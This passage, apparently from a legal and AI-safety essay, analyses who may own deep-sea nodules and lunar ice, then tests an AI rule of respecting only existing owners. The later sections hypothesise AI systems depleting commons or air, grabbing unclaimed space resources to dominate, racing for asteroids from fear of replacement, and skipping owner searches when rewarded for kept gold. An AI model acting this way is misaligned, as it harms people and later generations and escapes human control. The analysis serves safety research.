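The Metals Company's *TMC Welcomes Unanimous Decisions* (2026) calls the orders an important development for the rule of law, while the International Seabed Authority's *Statement on the Orders delivered by the Seabed Disputes Chamber* stresses that they do not prejudge the claims. The judges did not decide whether common heritage binds the United States, or whether a contractor breaks its contract when a sister company mines under American law. In a separate declaration, Judge Kittichaisaree wrote that the Chamber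 might later have to consider whether the companies were misusing their separate legal identities to evade the treaty.

The Council met in Jamaica from 13 to 24 July and extended NORI's contract by five years from 22 July. The extension does not end the inquiry, and the Authority can still suspend or terminate the contract for serious, persistent and wilful violations. TOML's contract expires on 11 January 2027. Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal* reports that the Council again failed to finish the rules for commercial mining. Eastwood and colleagues blame such delays for companies' growing interest in the American route.

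### Has the United States issued a permit?

NOAA certified The Metals Company's exploration application in 2026, a step before granting a licence. On 30 September the Conservation Council for Hawaiʻi and the Center for Biological Diversity sued the agency. According to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), NOAA had published none of the relevant documents, including studies of the environmental effects, although the 1980 Act requires public participation. The claim is about American procedure, so the groups could win without the court ruling on the common heritage of mankind.

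Mathlouthi (2026) wrote in October, in *The plume carries no flag*, that the United States "has begun to license commercial recovery" of nodules in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone. That seems premature, unless it means only that NOAA had begun to process applications. On 9 November The Metals Company said that it expected NOAA to decide by mid-December on both an exploration licence and a recovery permit, so it had neither at that point (Reuters, in Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026).

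A separate American decision on 20 November applied to federal waters and did not permit mining in the Area. *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (Tomassoni, 2026) describes a company's $6 million bid for access to 31.5 million acres of these waters. The United States has its own rights over the seabed there, so it did not need to rely on a freedom of the high seas.

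### Pollution without a boundary

Mathlouthi thinks lawyers have concentrated too much on who may take the nodules. Mining machines stir up clouds of sediment, and ships pump waste water back into the sea. The resulting plumes will drift beyond the licensed area, so even a state with every right to take nodules from one site may harm other sites that it has no right to disturb.

Mathlouthi argues that UNCLOS's environmental duties can be separated from its bargain over who gets the minerals. Under customary law, a state must prevent serious pollution, supervise its companies with due diligence and assess environmental effects before work begins. He argues that these duties bind the United States, partly because its practice supports them and partly because it joined the 1958 Convention on the High Seas. On this view, leaving the Authority out would increase American responsibility, because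 the United States alone would have licensed the mine.

This is a stronger basis for limiting American mining than the sharing rules, because it does not depend on the United States having accepted common heritage. But it only limits how a company may mine and does not stop the company from keeping the nodules. The standard is also vague. Article 209 of UNCLOS requires states to make their pollution rules for the Area at least as effective as the international ones. Mathlouthi accepts that this article does not bind the United States directly, but would use it as evidence of what due diligence requires. However, the Authority has not finished its rules for commercial mining, so a court would still have to decide how much sediment is too much.

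The 1972 London Convention on dumping at sea excludes waste from seabed mining because its negotiators assumed that a seabed regime would deal with it.

### Could states treat it like unregulated fishing?

The American comparison of nodules with fish can also work against American miners, because fishing on the high seas is no longer unrestricted. States cannot bind a state that has not joined a fishing treaty, but they can close their ports to its boats or refuse to buy its catch. Wang (2026), in *Combating unregulated mining*, proposes modelling measures against nodule mining on those already used against "illegal, unreported and unregulated" fishing. States would control access to their ports and markets and restrict subsidies.

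These measures would not require proof that the United States was a party to the common heritage system. A state may generally decide which goods and ships to admit, subject to its trade agreements and other treaties. The measures would also give treaty parties a practical way to refuse recognition to nodules mined without the Authority's consent.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, NOAA would supervise American-licensed mining, so the mining would not be unregulated in the ordinary sense, and Wang's label depends partly on the disputed claim that only the Authority's rules count. Second, a fishing boat registered in a small country usually has to land its catch in another country, but an American miner could bring nodules home to American ports and a very large market. Foreign port controls would stop the miner only if it needed a foreign refinery or foreign customers.

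## Can anyone own what is taken from the Moon?

Nearly every country with a space programme accepts the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, but unlike the detailed treaty on seabed minerals, it never mentions natural resources. The dispute over the Moon is therefore about what the treaty allows, whereas the seabed dispute is about whom the treaty binds.

Suppose a company lands a machine in a dark crater near the Moon's north pole, heats the soil and collects a tonne of water ice. It wants to sell the ice to a nearby foreign research base, which could use it as drinking water or split it into hydrogen and oxygen for rocket fuel. Whether the company owns the ice depends on how one reads the law. The ice could be a *res nullius* that the company has made its own, part of a *res communis* that nobody may take, or part of the common heritage of mankind.

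### Two articles and two gaps

Article I of the Outer Space Treaty makes the Moon "free for exploration and use by all States" and requires "free access to all areas" (United Nations, 2002). Exploration and use must be "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries", but the article does not specify anyone's share. Article II bars "national appropriation" of the Moon by a claim of sovereignty, by "use or occupation" or "by any other means".

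These articles give the Moon much the same status as the high seas. Before 1967, lawyers presumed that a state could acquire the Moon much as it could acquire unclaimed land (Oliver 2023, *Past as Prologue*), but Article II ended that possibility.

A company would have a weak argument that the ban on "national" appropriation does not apply to it because it is not a nation. Article VI makes states responsible for what their companies do in space and requires them to authorise and supervise those activities. A state can hardly authorise a company to make an appropriation that the state may not make itself.

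It is much harder to say whether the ban covers material extracted from the Moon. Nobody may appropriate the Moon, but a tonne of ice in a tank might no longer count as part of it. Under Article VIII, a machine still belongs to its owner after it lands, so the treaty clearly allows some property there. But the machine already had an owner before launch, so this rule doesn't settle whether anyone can come to own the ice.

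### Ice as a fish

Oliver thinks Roman law can answer the question. The Moon would remain a *res communis*, like the Roman sea. The ice would be ownerless, like the fish in that sea, until the company removed it and brought it under control.

Under this rule the company has no right to ice that is still in the ground, so it can't declare a whole crater its reserve, which would amount to claiming territory. Oliver leaves open whether digging the ice up is enough to "remove" it from the Moon. That matters to the buyer because this ice will never leave the Moon.

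Oliver also relies on the word "use" in Article I. In 1959 the UN General Assembly referred to the "exploration and exploitation" of outer space when it set up the committee that later drafted the treaty. In 1966 the French delegate told the drafters that "use" meant exploitation, and several others agreed. But he also wanted the treaty to define the word, and it doesn't. The drafting history shows that some governments had exploitation in mind, but not that all of them agreed to it.

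Capurso (2018), in *The Non-Appropriation Principle*, defends a version of the comparison with the sea but points out another difficulty with it. A Roman jurist might have thought of outer space as the sea and the Moon as a new island in it, and a new island belonged to the first person to occupy it. Article II rules out acquiring the Moon this way. So the treaty, not Roman law, puts the Moon in the same class as the sea, and Roman law alone can't show that the treaty puts lunar ice in the same class as fish.

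### Ice as a piece of the Moon

On a stricter reading, taking the ice is itself appropriation. Capurso sets out the argument that a ban on appropriating a whole thing also covers its parts, so nobody may use the Moon in a way that consumes any of it. This argument has some force because the Moon consists of its rock and ice, whereas a sea is still a sea without its fish. A state that may take one tonne at a time may in principle take the whole Moon.

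Capurso objects that people could then never settle in space without depending on supplies from Earth. That is a good reason to want a different rule, but it doesn't show what states agreed to in 1967. Their actions soon afterwards are better evidence. In 1969 and 1970, American astronauts and a Soviet probe brought back lunar rocks, which would have been unlawful if Article II banned all removal. A supporter of the strict reading can reply that Article I separately protects scientific investigation, and that taking rocks to study is different from taking fuel to sell.

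The strict reading is most convincing for small asteroids. Suppose a company mines an asteroid of 10,000 tonnes until nothing is left. If the company comes to own each tonne it removes, it ends up with an entire celestial body without ever having claimed one. Capurso thinks this would breach Article II, but can't find the point at which lawful mining becomes appropriation. As with the last plot on the settlers' island, if taking the final tonne is wrong, it is hard to say why taking the one before it was not.

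Capurso proposes that states agree on which objects count as celestial bodies. They could list the Sun and the planets, dwarf planets and moons known in 2018, a total of 199 objects, or they could set a minimum diameter of 550 kilometres. Anything off the list or below the minimum would be a *res nullius*, which a company could own outright. Either rule would be arbitrary but easy to apply, like the old three-mile limit at sea. Either would work better than a 1964 proposal to count only objects that nobody can move from their natural orbits, which would have let a company make an asteroid ownable by moving it. But none of these definitions settles the status of the ice, because the Moon is a celestial body under all of them.

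### Ice as common heritage

Under Article 11 of the 1979 Moon Agreement, the Moon and its natural resources are "the common heritage of mankind". No state, organisation or person may own the surface, the ground beneath it or "natural resources in place", so the ban applies to companies as well as states.

The words "in place" may also let the company avoid the ban. Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) notes that they limit the ban to resources not yet removed. The organisation, which has observer status at the UN's space committee, wants private companies to be able to own what they extract. On its reading, the company could own the tonne of ice in its tank.

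This fits the words "in place" but not the rest of Article 11. The parties promised to set up an international regime for the Moon's resources when exploitation "is about to become feasible". One of the regime's purposes would be an "equitable sharing" of the benefits, with special consideration for developing countries and countries that had helped to explore the Moon. All activities involving the resources must be compatible with the regime's purposes, so a company that kept all the profit from its mining would have trouble showing that it had met this requirement.

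The company also has nobody to ask for permission, because the regime does not exist. The seabed treaty created an authority, but the parties to the Moon Agreement only promised to create a regime later. In the meantime, Article 6 lets them collect samples and, in the course of scientific work, use lunar material in "quantities appropriate for the support of their missions". The scientists at the base could therefore dig up a tonne of ice for drinking water, but it is much less clear that they could buy the same tonne from a company.

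| | The ice is like a fish | The ice is a piece of the Moon | The ice is common heritage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may take it from the ground? | Anyone whose state authorises it | Nobody, except perhaps for science | Scientific missions, and others under a regime that does not yet exist |
| Who owns it in the tank? | The company | Nobody | Disputed |
| What can other countries demand? | Access to the rest of the Moon | That the mining stop | A fair share of the benefits |

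Few states have joined the Moon Agreement. The United States, Russia and China never did, and Saudi Arabia has withdrawn. This makes it far harder to argue that the Agreement's rules have become customary law than to argue the same about the seabed rules, which most countries have accepted. For most companies that might mine the Moon, common heritage is therefore a proposal about what the law should be.

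### Does the comparison with fish hold?

That leaves the first two readings, and the first depends heavily on fish. Ice differs from fish in two ways that matter.

Fish reproduce, so a moderate catch leaves as many for next year, but ice on the Moon does not replenish on any timescale that matters to a miner. Oliver concedes that the Roman rules assumed practically unlimited resources, and would add rules to make mining sustainable.

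This weakens Oliver's argument less than it seems to. Roman law also let people keep gems and pebbles from the beach, which do not reproduce either, so the argument would still work with a pebble in place of the fish. Oliver also cites an estimate of at least 600 million tonnes of ice around the Moon's north pole alone, and a mine that took 1,000 tonnes a year would need 600,000 years to use that up.

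A mine needs ice that machines can reach, close to sunlight for power and level ground for landing. Suppose the best such site holds 20,000 tonnes and the first company takes 2,000 tonnes a year. A country that arrives in the eleventh year has the same legal right to mine there as the company had, but the ice there is gone. In Locke's terms, the company has left enough ice for others elsewhere, but not ice that is as good.

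The second difference is that ice, unlike fish, stays in one place. A fishing boat hauls in its net and leaves the water open to the next boat, but an ice mine needs diggers, heaters and tanks at one site for years, and nobody else can dig in the same pit. While the company works there, it has most of the benefits of owning the ground, even though it has no title to it.

A lunar mine is more like a Roman house on the beach than a caught fish. Roman law gave the builder the plot only while the house stood, and a similar rule would suit a mine quite well. The comparison is imperfect because the beach was still there after the house fell down, while a mining company leaves a pit from which the ice has been removed.

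The treaty already contains part of such a rule. Under Article IX, states must act with "due regard" for one another's interests, and must consult other countries before doing anything that might cause them harmful interference. Article XII allows other parties to the treaty to visit stations and equipment on the Moon, on a basis of reciprocity and with reasonable notice. In Hohfeld's terms, the company has a liberty to dig, and its state has a claim-right that other states consult it before they interfere, but neither has a claim-right that everybody else stay away.

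### Laws passed on Earth

Several countries have adopted the first reading in their own laws. A 2015 American statute entitles citizens to own, use and sell the space resources they obtain, and declares that the United States is not claiming sovereignty over any celestial body. Luxembourg followed in 2017 with a law that lets people own space resources and requires companies to get a government licence before going after them. The United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed their own laws.

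Critics, including Russia, see these laws as a way round Article II. Nobody can give away what they do not own, so if the United States gives its companies lunar ice, it seems to be treating the ice as its own. The usual reply is that the United States does not give them the ice, but only recognises that whoever takes an ownerless thing owns it, just as its courts recognise a fisher's title to tuna caught on the high seas.

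The reply works if the ice is like the tuna, which is the point in dispute. The American statute doesn't settle this, because it protects only resources that a company obtains in line with the international obligations of the United States. If Article II forbids extraction, the company has no right under the statute to what it extracts.

If an American company sold the tonne of ice, an American court would probably treat the buyer as the owner. Courts in other countries could do the same by applying the law they normally apply to goods, because the Outer Space Treaty has no equivalent of the seabed rule that forbids states to recognise a miner's title.

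The United States has also looked for support abroad. In 2020 it launched the Artemis Accords, a non-binding set of principles for exploring the Moon and other celestial bodies. The signatories affirm that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". Oliver counted 33 signatories in 2023, among them France, India and Japan, and more have joined since.

The word "inherently" leaves room for some extraction, such as mining an asteroid until it is gone, to count as appropriation. The signatories can say how they read Article II, but they cannot decide its meaning for Russia and China, which have not signed. Under the general law of treaties, later practice settles what a treaty means only if it shows that the parties as a whole agree.

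The Accords also provide for "safety zones". A country tells others where it is working and what it is doing there, and they coordinate with it before they enter the area. The zone should be reasonable in size and should end when the work does. Such zones make sense because a rocket that lands near a mine can blast it with dust and gravel. But a zone with a radius of one kilometre would cover an entire crater two kilometres wide. The country would not own the crater, and others would still have a right of access, yet in practice the first to arrive would decide how anyone else could work there.

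### The principles that the UN is drafting

The most inclusive attempt to settle these questions is taking place in Vienna, in a working group of the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS). According to UNOOSA's *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*, the group has until 2027 to finish a set of recommended principles. The committee would have to accept them by consensus, and the UN General Assembly could then adopt them as a resolution.

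The group's first text was COPUOS's *Initial draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (2025), which appeared in March of that year. In July the group's chair and vice-chair, Freeland and Ahmed (2025), in *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities*, separated the points on which states broadly agreed from those on which they did not. States agreed that mining must not amount to national appropriation, which Article II already requires. They did not agree on four proposals that would decide what happens to the ice:

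- Extraction does not "inherently" count as appropriation, a phrase that matches the Artemis Accords.
- A state may set up a temporary safety zone around a mining site.
- Miners must avoid using up the resources of an area or destroying a celestial body.
- States may later work out rules for sharing the benefits.

The last of these would only have listed benefit-sharing as a subject for future work, but some governments would not accept even that. Delegates also had not agreed whether the ban on appropriation should cover "any part of" outer space. Including that phrase would strengthen the argument that a tonne of ice is part of the Moon and so cannot be appropriated.

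One of the agreed points would require states to restore the areas they had mined to their original condition, as far as practicable. This is hard to apply to mining, because a company can fill in a pit and remove its machines but can't put back ice that has been burned as rocket fuel.

The first proposal seemed to gain support later in the year. Space Renaissance International reported that in September 2025 the group had provisionally added similar wording on extraction to the main text. The organisation also supports the proposal against using up resources, to protect latecomers, but thinks consultation between states would be enough. It opposes an international body that could approve mining. At least one government wants states to consider creating a body to check that miners follow the law.

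In April 2026 the chair, Steven Freeland, told the committee's legal subcommittee of plans for a single consolidated draft by early September and up to six further meetings, with the aim of reaching consensus by 2027. This account comes from an automatic transcript of the meeting, the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*.

The consolidated draft came out in September, and the first of the meetings took place on the 24th. In *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS*, Ünüvar (2026) writes that Freeland had selected, combined or removed the alternatives in earlier versions, though governments can still change the text before the subcommittee meets again in April 2027. Ünüvar thinks the principles may become the foundation of international law on space resources, even though they will not be binding.

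They could have that effect without amending the treaty. If every government on the committee accepts that extraction is not inherently appropriation, any of them would find it hard to argue later that the company broke Article II merely by extracting material. But consensus also gives each government a reason to accept ambiguous words, such as "inherently", that it can interpret in its own way. Many governments did this with the seabed declaration of 1970.

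## What would an AI that respects only existing owners treat as free to take?

An AI system that mines ice on the Moon or runs a fishing fleet needs a rule about what it may take. One simple rule is to leave other people's property alone, but that rule doesn't protect the many things people depend on that nobody owns.

This owner-only constraint lets an AI do anything except infringe a claim-right that an owner on its list holds at the time. The AI may therefore take away other people's liberties, which are not claim-rights, and ignore rights that people hold as members of the public rather than as owners. Because only present rights count, it may also ignore people who are not yet born, and because only listed owners count, it may ignore anyone whom the list's writer left out.

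Suppose the list treats people as the owners of their own bodies, as Locke did, since otherwise the rule would not even forbid murder.

None of the sources discussed below proposes exactly this rule or works through the cases that follow. The verdicts come from applying the definition to the three legal categories.

### Nobody's, everybody's and humanity's

The AI would treat any *res nullius* as free to take. For a shell on a beach, taking it is both right and lawful. But a rule of respecting only existing owners, like the Roman rules of first possession, sets no limit on how much can be taken. A hunter could take only what his strength and the length of the day allowed, whereas an AI directing ten thousand boats could continue until nothing was left. Everyone else would lose the liberty to take those things, but the rule does not protect that liberty because it is not ownership.

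The AI may also take fish from a *res communis* such as the open sea, and even take over the sea itself. It could put a barrier across a fishing ground and shut out every other boat without taking anything from an owner. The Roman fisherman whom a villa owner turned away did have a claim-right against obstruction, but he had it as a member of the public, so the constraint doesn't cover it. For the same reason, the AI may use up the common, so a private lake, which has an owner, would be safer from it than the ocean.

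Whether the AI would treat the common heritage of mankind as free to take depends on whether its programmer lists mankind as an owner. Under UNCLOS, mankind is probably a beneficiary of the seabed minerals and not an ordinary owner, so an AI given a list of only ordinary owners would treat the minerals as free to take. A programmer who included mankind would have to decide who can consent on its behalf.

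### A wreck, a fish stock, a nodule and the air

Suppose an underwater robot finds a chest of gold coins in an old wreck, and no register names an owner. If the AI that controls the robot assumes that the gold therefore has no owner, it may keep it. But American courts presume that a wreck still has an owner, and an insurer may well have a claim-right that the AI has failed to notice. The constraint to respect existing owners would protect the insurer, so the AI's mistake is about whether an owner exists. If the developers reward the AI for the gold it keeps, though, it gains by not looking for owners.

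A more cautious AI would treat anything people made as owned until it had searched for the owner and given public notice. It could still raise the coins and hold them for the owner, as a salvor does. This precaution would also protect a firm that had lost track of its own AI system, but not natural things such as land or ice, which may never have had an owner.

The fish stock is a harder case because nobody has made a mistake about who owns what. Suppose the AI's fleet catches all 50,000 tuna in a high-seas stock, one after another. None of the catches, not even the last, infringes an owner's right. A complete and accurate list of owners would not change this, because the rules protecting the stock are conservation duties that states have under treaties and customary law.

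An AI could know all the facts about a seabed nodule and still go wrong, because its list of the ways people can hold things might omit the one that applies. If its designers copied the list from American law, the holder of an American permit could take the nodule, but that permit would not be enough under a list copied from UNCLOS. The same can happen with land. An AI that took its list from the 1971 ruling against the Yolngu clans would have treated their land as the Crown's alone, although the judge found that they had a working system of law.

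Nobody owns the air either. If the AI releases a poisonous gas and people breathe it in, the gas injures their bodies, so the constraint forbids this. But suppose the AI's factories instead remove oxygen from the atmosphere. Nothing harmful enters anyone's body, and the AI has taken only unowned oxygen. Whether it has infringed anyone's right depends on how its designers have defined a person's right in their own body.

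### Boundaries around people

Several AI researchers have tried to define safety in terms of boundaries and have run into the same problem. Andrew Critch uses "boundary" to mean an approximate causal separation between regions of physical or abstract space. Lakin (2023), in *Boundaries / Membranes [technical]*, lists some of his examples, including a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, and a national border that separates a state from its neighbours or international waters.

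Critch warns that not every constraint or social norm counts as a boundary in his sense. Skin and fences fit his definition well, but many legal rights do not. No physical barrier separates humanity's nodules from anyone who wants them, and none separated the insurers' gold from the rest of the ocean floor. An AI that looked only for boundaries of this kind would probably miss the rights to both.

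David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, hopes to use boundaries to give early AI systems a minimal morality. Designers would formalise a few prohibitions that keep people safe and leave the rest of ethics for later. He says an AI pierces a boundary when it makes a simplified model of that boundary less accurate. For example, a model might represent the outside world as affecting a person through the senses. Ordinary speech fits this model, but a sound loud enough to cause damage makes it less accurate.

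In the comments on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"*, a reader asked whether destroying all of someone's food sources, without touching their body, would pierce the boundary. Dalrymple answered "almost surely not" and said this was why an AI would also need a handful of constructive goals, such as providing clean water and food and keeping the atmosphere fit for people.

The reader also asked about covering a house in concrete with somebody inside. Dalrymple thought this would probably pierce the boundary, because people can normally walk out of their houses and move about. On this view, shutting everyone out of a fishing ground would probably still not be a violation.

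Somebody else suggested extending the boundaries to property, which would protect the food. The reply was that a person's food sources usually belong to a farmer. The farmer's rights would stop an AI from burning the crops, but not from buying the farm or using up an unowned river that waters it.

In Lakin and Dalrymple's *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), Lakin later suggested that protecting boundaries would not be enough for safety, and that designers would probably also have to specify things like clean water and clean air. Dalrymple agreed. A commenter added that the boundaries of property vary with culture, local law and custom, and proposed building systems that match whatever boundaries the law already protects. Such systems would be easier to introduce, but they would leave out whatever the law leaves out.

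A comment on *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* describes an AI that takes nothing. It runs the whole economy until people have forgotten how to run it themselves, then stops maintaining the systems that keep them alive. Lakin replied that if the AI had promised to support people, breaking the promise would be a kind of theft, but that answer applies only if the AI has made such a promise.

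Dalrymple had already included natural resources in an earlier proposal. In August 2022 he described a "night watchman", a single dominant AI that would guarantee everyone a basic level of security and do nothing more. (The name comes from Nozick's term for a minimal state.) *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* (2023) quotes his formula for what this AI should maximise. It can be written as

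U = min over all citizens *i* of min(−*vᵢ*, −*sᵢ*)

where *vᵢ* is how badly somebody has violated citizen *i*'s boundaries, and *sᵢ* is how far the citizen falls short of "baseline access to natural resources". Both are zero if nothing is wrong. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Citizen | Boundary violation (−*v*) | Shortfall in resources (−*s*) | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 0 | 0 |
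| Ben | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Chloe | 0 | −5 | −5 |

The night watchman's score is −5, and it can raise that only by getting Chloe more of what she lacks. Without the second term, the score would be −2 even if Chloe ran out of water.

The formula guarantees a minimum rather than an equal share, so it is closer to Nozick's weaker proviso than to Steiner's global fund. Once everybody has the baseline, the formula places no limit on who takes the rest. Somebody would also have to decide how high the baseline should be.

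### Taking without attacking anybody

Most of the resources that nobody owns are in space. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), describes how a country with a lead in AI could come to dominate the world without attacking anyone, for example by seizing unclaimed resources such as the high seas, patents and especially the solar energy that misses Earth. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that captured all the rest would not deprive any landowner on Earth of sunlight.

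Davidson is writing about countries and companies, not AI systems that have a rule to follow. But an AI working for such a country could carry out the whole plan without breaking a rule to respect only existing owners.

He is unsure whether a country could get ahead in this way. If it produced 60 per cent of the world's output and could grab only 60 per cent of the new resources, its share would stay the same. But a country might make a temporary lead permanent by taking resources while it is ahead. Suppose a country produces 90 per cent of world output because its technology is far better. Other countries can catch up on technology once it reaches its limits, but if the leader has already taken 90 per cent of the solar system's resources, they will still be unable to match its output.

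Davidson thinks a country could outgrow the world without breaking any international norms. That is doubtful for this part of the plan, because treaties bar states from claiming the high seas or outer space. But an AI that respected only existing owners would have no reason to obey either ban.

Eric Neyman, who works on aligning AI, independently developed an idea much like Dalrymple's. In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025), he proposes a superhuman AI that would keep the peace between countries and, as a separate duty, prevent "premature claims to space". To explain why, he imagines a treaty of 1700 in which England gives the other great powers all of Canada in exchange for the Milky Way outside Earth. Neyman thinks such a treaty should not count today, because the powers of 1700 could not speak for later generations and did not know how much they were giving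 away.

One reader of Neyman's proposal pointed out that countries negotiating under an enforced peace need to know what happens if they fail to agree. On Earth, they could fall back on present property rights. There is no obvious equivalent for unclaimed resources in space, because they have no existing owners.

A rule that gives everything to the first taker could also be wasteful. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) considers a future in which anyone may use whatever they can grab and defend. Colonists might then burn huge amounts of energy to send out more and faster probes and arrive before their rivals. The paper leaves open how serious this waste would be. It proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a guardian AI, which would protect property rights and also enforce any rules against racing. Protecting property rights alone would not prevent racing,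 because a colonist who races to an unclaimed star takes nothing from an owner.

Dalrymple, Neyman and Forethought all start by protecting people against attack, then add something to cover resources that nobody owns. This is some evidence that the gap is real and does not come from one badly drafted definition.

### Would AIs with property of their own hold back?

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, proposes letting AIs earn wages and own things. He thinks they might then respect human property out of self-interest, because if some AIs robbed humans, every other AI would have to worry about being robbed next.

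Assadi compares this to Alaska, whose wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the constitution and take it all, and Alaska could not stop them by force. He thinks the main reason they do not is that nobody would trust property rights afterwards, and the economy would collapse.

Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), also want AIs to have property rights, along with rights to make contracts and sue for harm. They rely more on trade than Assadi does, arguing that humans and AIs would gain far more from years of exchange than from trying to destroy each other. Assadi's argument is meant to work even if human labour becomes worthless and people live off their land and shares.

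His argument covers things that already have owners but does not seem to extend to unowned things. Every owner would feel less secure if AIs seized Alaska, but none would have a reason to worry if an AI took an unowned asteroid. An AI with property might even defend the first-taker rule, because the rule would protect what it had already taken.

Fear of being replaced could also make the problem worse. Assadi expects each generation of AIs to face replacement by better ones. If the next generation will reach the asteroids faster, the current one has a reason to take as many as it can now.

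AIs might still agree on limits, since a race would waste resources and any of them could arrive late. Those that owned farms would also want rain for their crops. But these reasons are separate from the argument about property, and they protect only what the AIs themselves need, which doesn't include breathable air, however wealthy the AIs are.

Assadi adds in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), that a weaker party is safe from a stronger one "provided that you both originated in the same system of property rights". The interviewer, Daniel Filan, brought up sloths, which are losing their forests to people. Assadi answered that sloths cannot understand land ownership or negotiate for reservations.

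He calls the British colonisation of Tasmania the clearest human case of total expropriation, and says the settlers found no Tasmanian authorities to negotiate with. There is reason for some caution about this explanation, because colonial lawyers wrongly said something similar about mainland Australia. Whether two peoples share a property system depends partly on what the stronger one is willing to recognise.

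Assadi puts the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement at 5 to 10 per cent even if AIs have property rights, as he proposes, and perhaps twice that if they do not. He worries most about a single AI that becomes powerful so quickly that it no longer needs anyone else's trust.

### Two ways to repair the rule

A defender of the owner-only constraint could reply that people own their bodies, so any depletion that injures them will eventually break the rule. They could also reply that developers could make an AI follow the law as well, including rules that protect no particular owner. The table shows how much each addition would change.

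| May the AI do this? | Owner-only constraint | With a broad right against bodily injury | With a duty to follow the law as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep gold from a wreck whose owner it has not noticed | Yes, by mistake | Yes, by mistake | Usually only if a court or public authority agrees |
| Catch an entire fish stock | Yes | Yes, unless people starve | Not where a catch limit binds it |
| Sell a nodule without the Seabed Authority's contract | Yes, unless humanity is on the list | Yes, unless humanity is on the list | It depends on whose law it follows |
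| Use up the oxygen in the air | Yes, if the right in one's body is narrow | Not once this harms people | Not where the law protects the air |

The first reply works well for the worst cases. Criminal law does not excuse someone for pumping the air out of an occupied room just because nobody owned the air. An AI's designers could likewise define bodily injury to include suffocation as well as poisoning. Dalrymple's answer about food shows that they would have to include suffocation deliberately, because a technical definition of a boundary may leave it out.

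Even a broad definition of injury misses some losses. A fishing crew that can no longer reach its fishing ground may find other work and stay healthy. An AI that considers only present injuries may also stop too late for the air or the fish to recover. Its designers could make it consider future injuries, but some of the people who will suffer them may not have been born yet, and the constraint covers only rights that somebody holds now.

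Many small takings are an even harder case. Suppose that 10,000 AI systems each lower the oxygen in the atmosphere by a thousandth of a percentage point. Together they lower it from 21 per cent to a dangerous 11, though none would have hurt anybody by acting alone.

Following the law would solve much of this problem, since governments can set a total limit and divide it among users. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey human laws. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) explains that under this proposal an AI could have legal duties without the full rights of a legal person. An AI might therefore have to respect a fishing quota even if it could not own fish.

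But somebody has to choose which laws the AI follows. *Law-Following AI 1*, an earlier post by O'Keefe, defined a law-following AI as one that rigorously complies with "some defined set of human-originating rules", as if they applied to it in the same way as to a human. O'Keefe told a reader of the post that the set need not include every law. The choice between American law and UNCLOS could decide whether the AI treats a seabed nodule as free to take.

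The AI would also follow laws as a human does. Many rules about unowned things are in treaties between states, which usually apply to private people only through national law. If the AI ran a fishing fleet registered in a country that hadn't joined the fisheries treaties, it could obey every law that applied to it and still deplete the fish stocks.

An AI that followed the law would have no settled rule for ice on the Moon, because governments still disagree about whether anyone may own it. The AI would also repeat any legal mistake about who counts as an owner, such as the 1971 ruling by an Australian court that the Yolngu did not own their traditional land.
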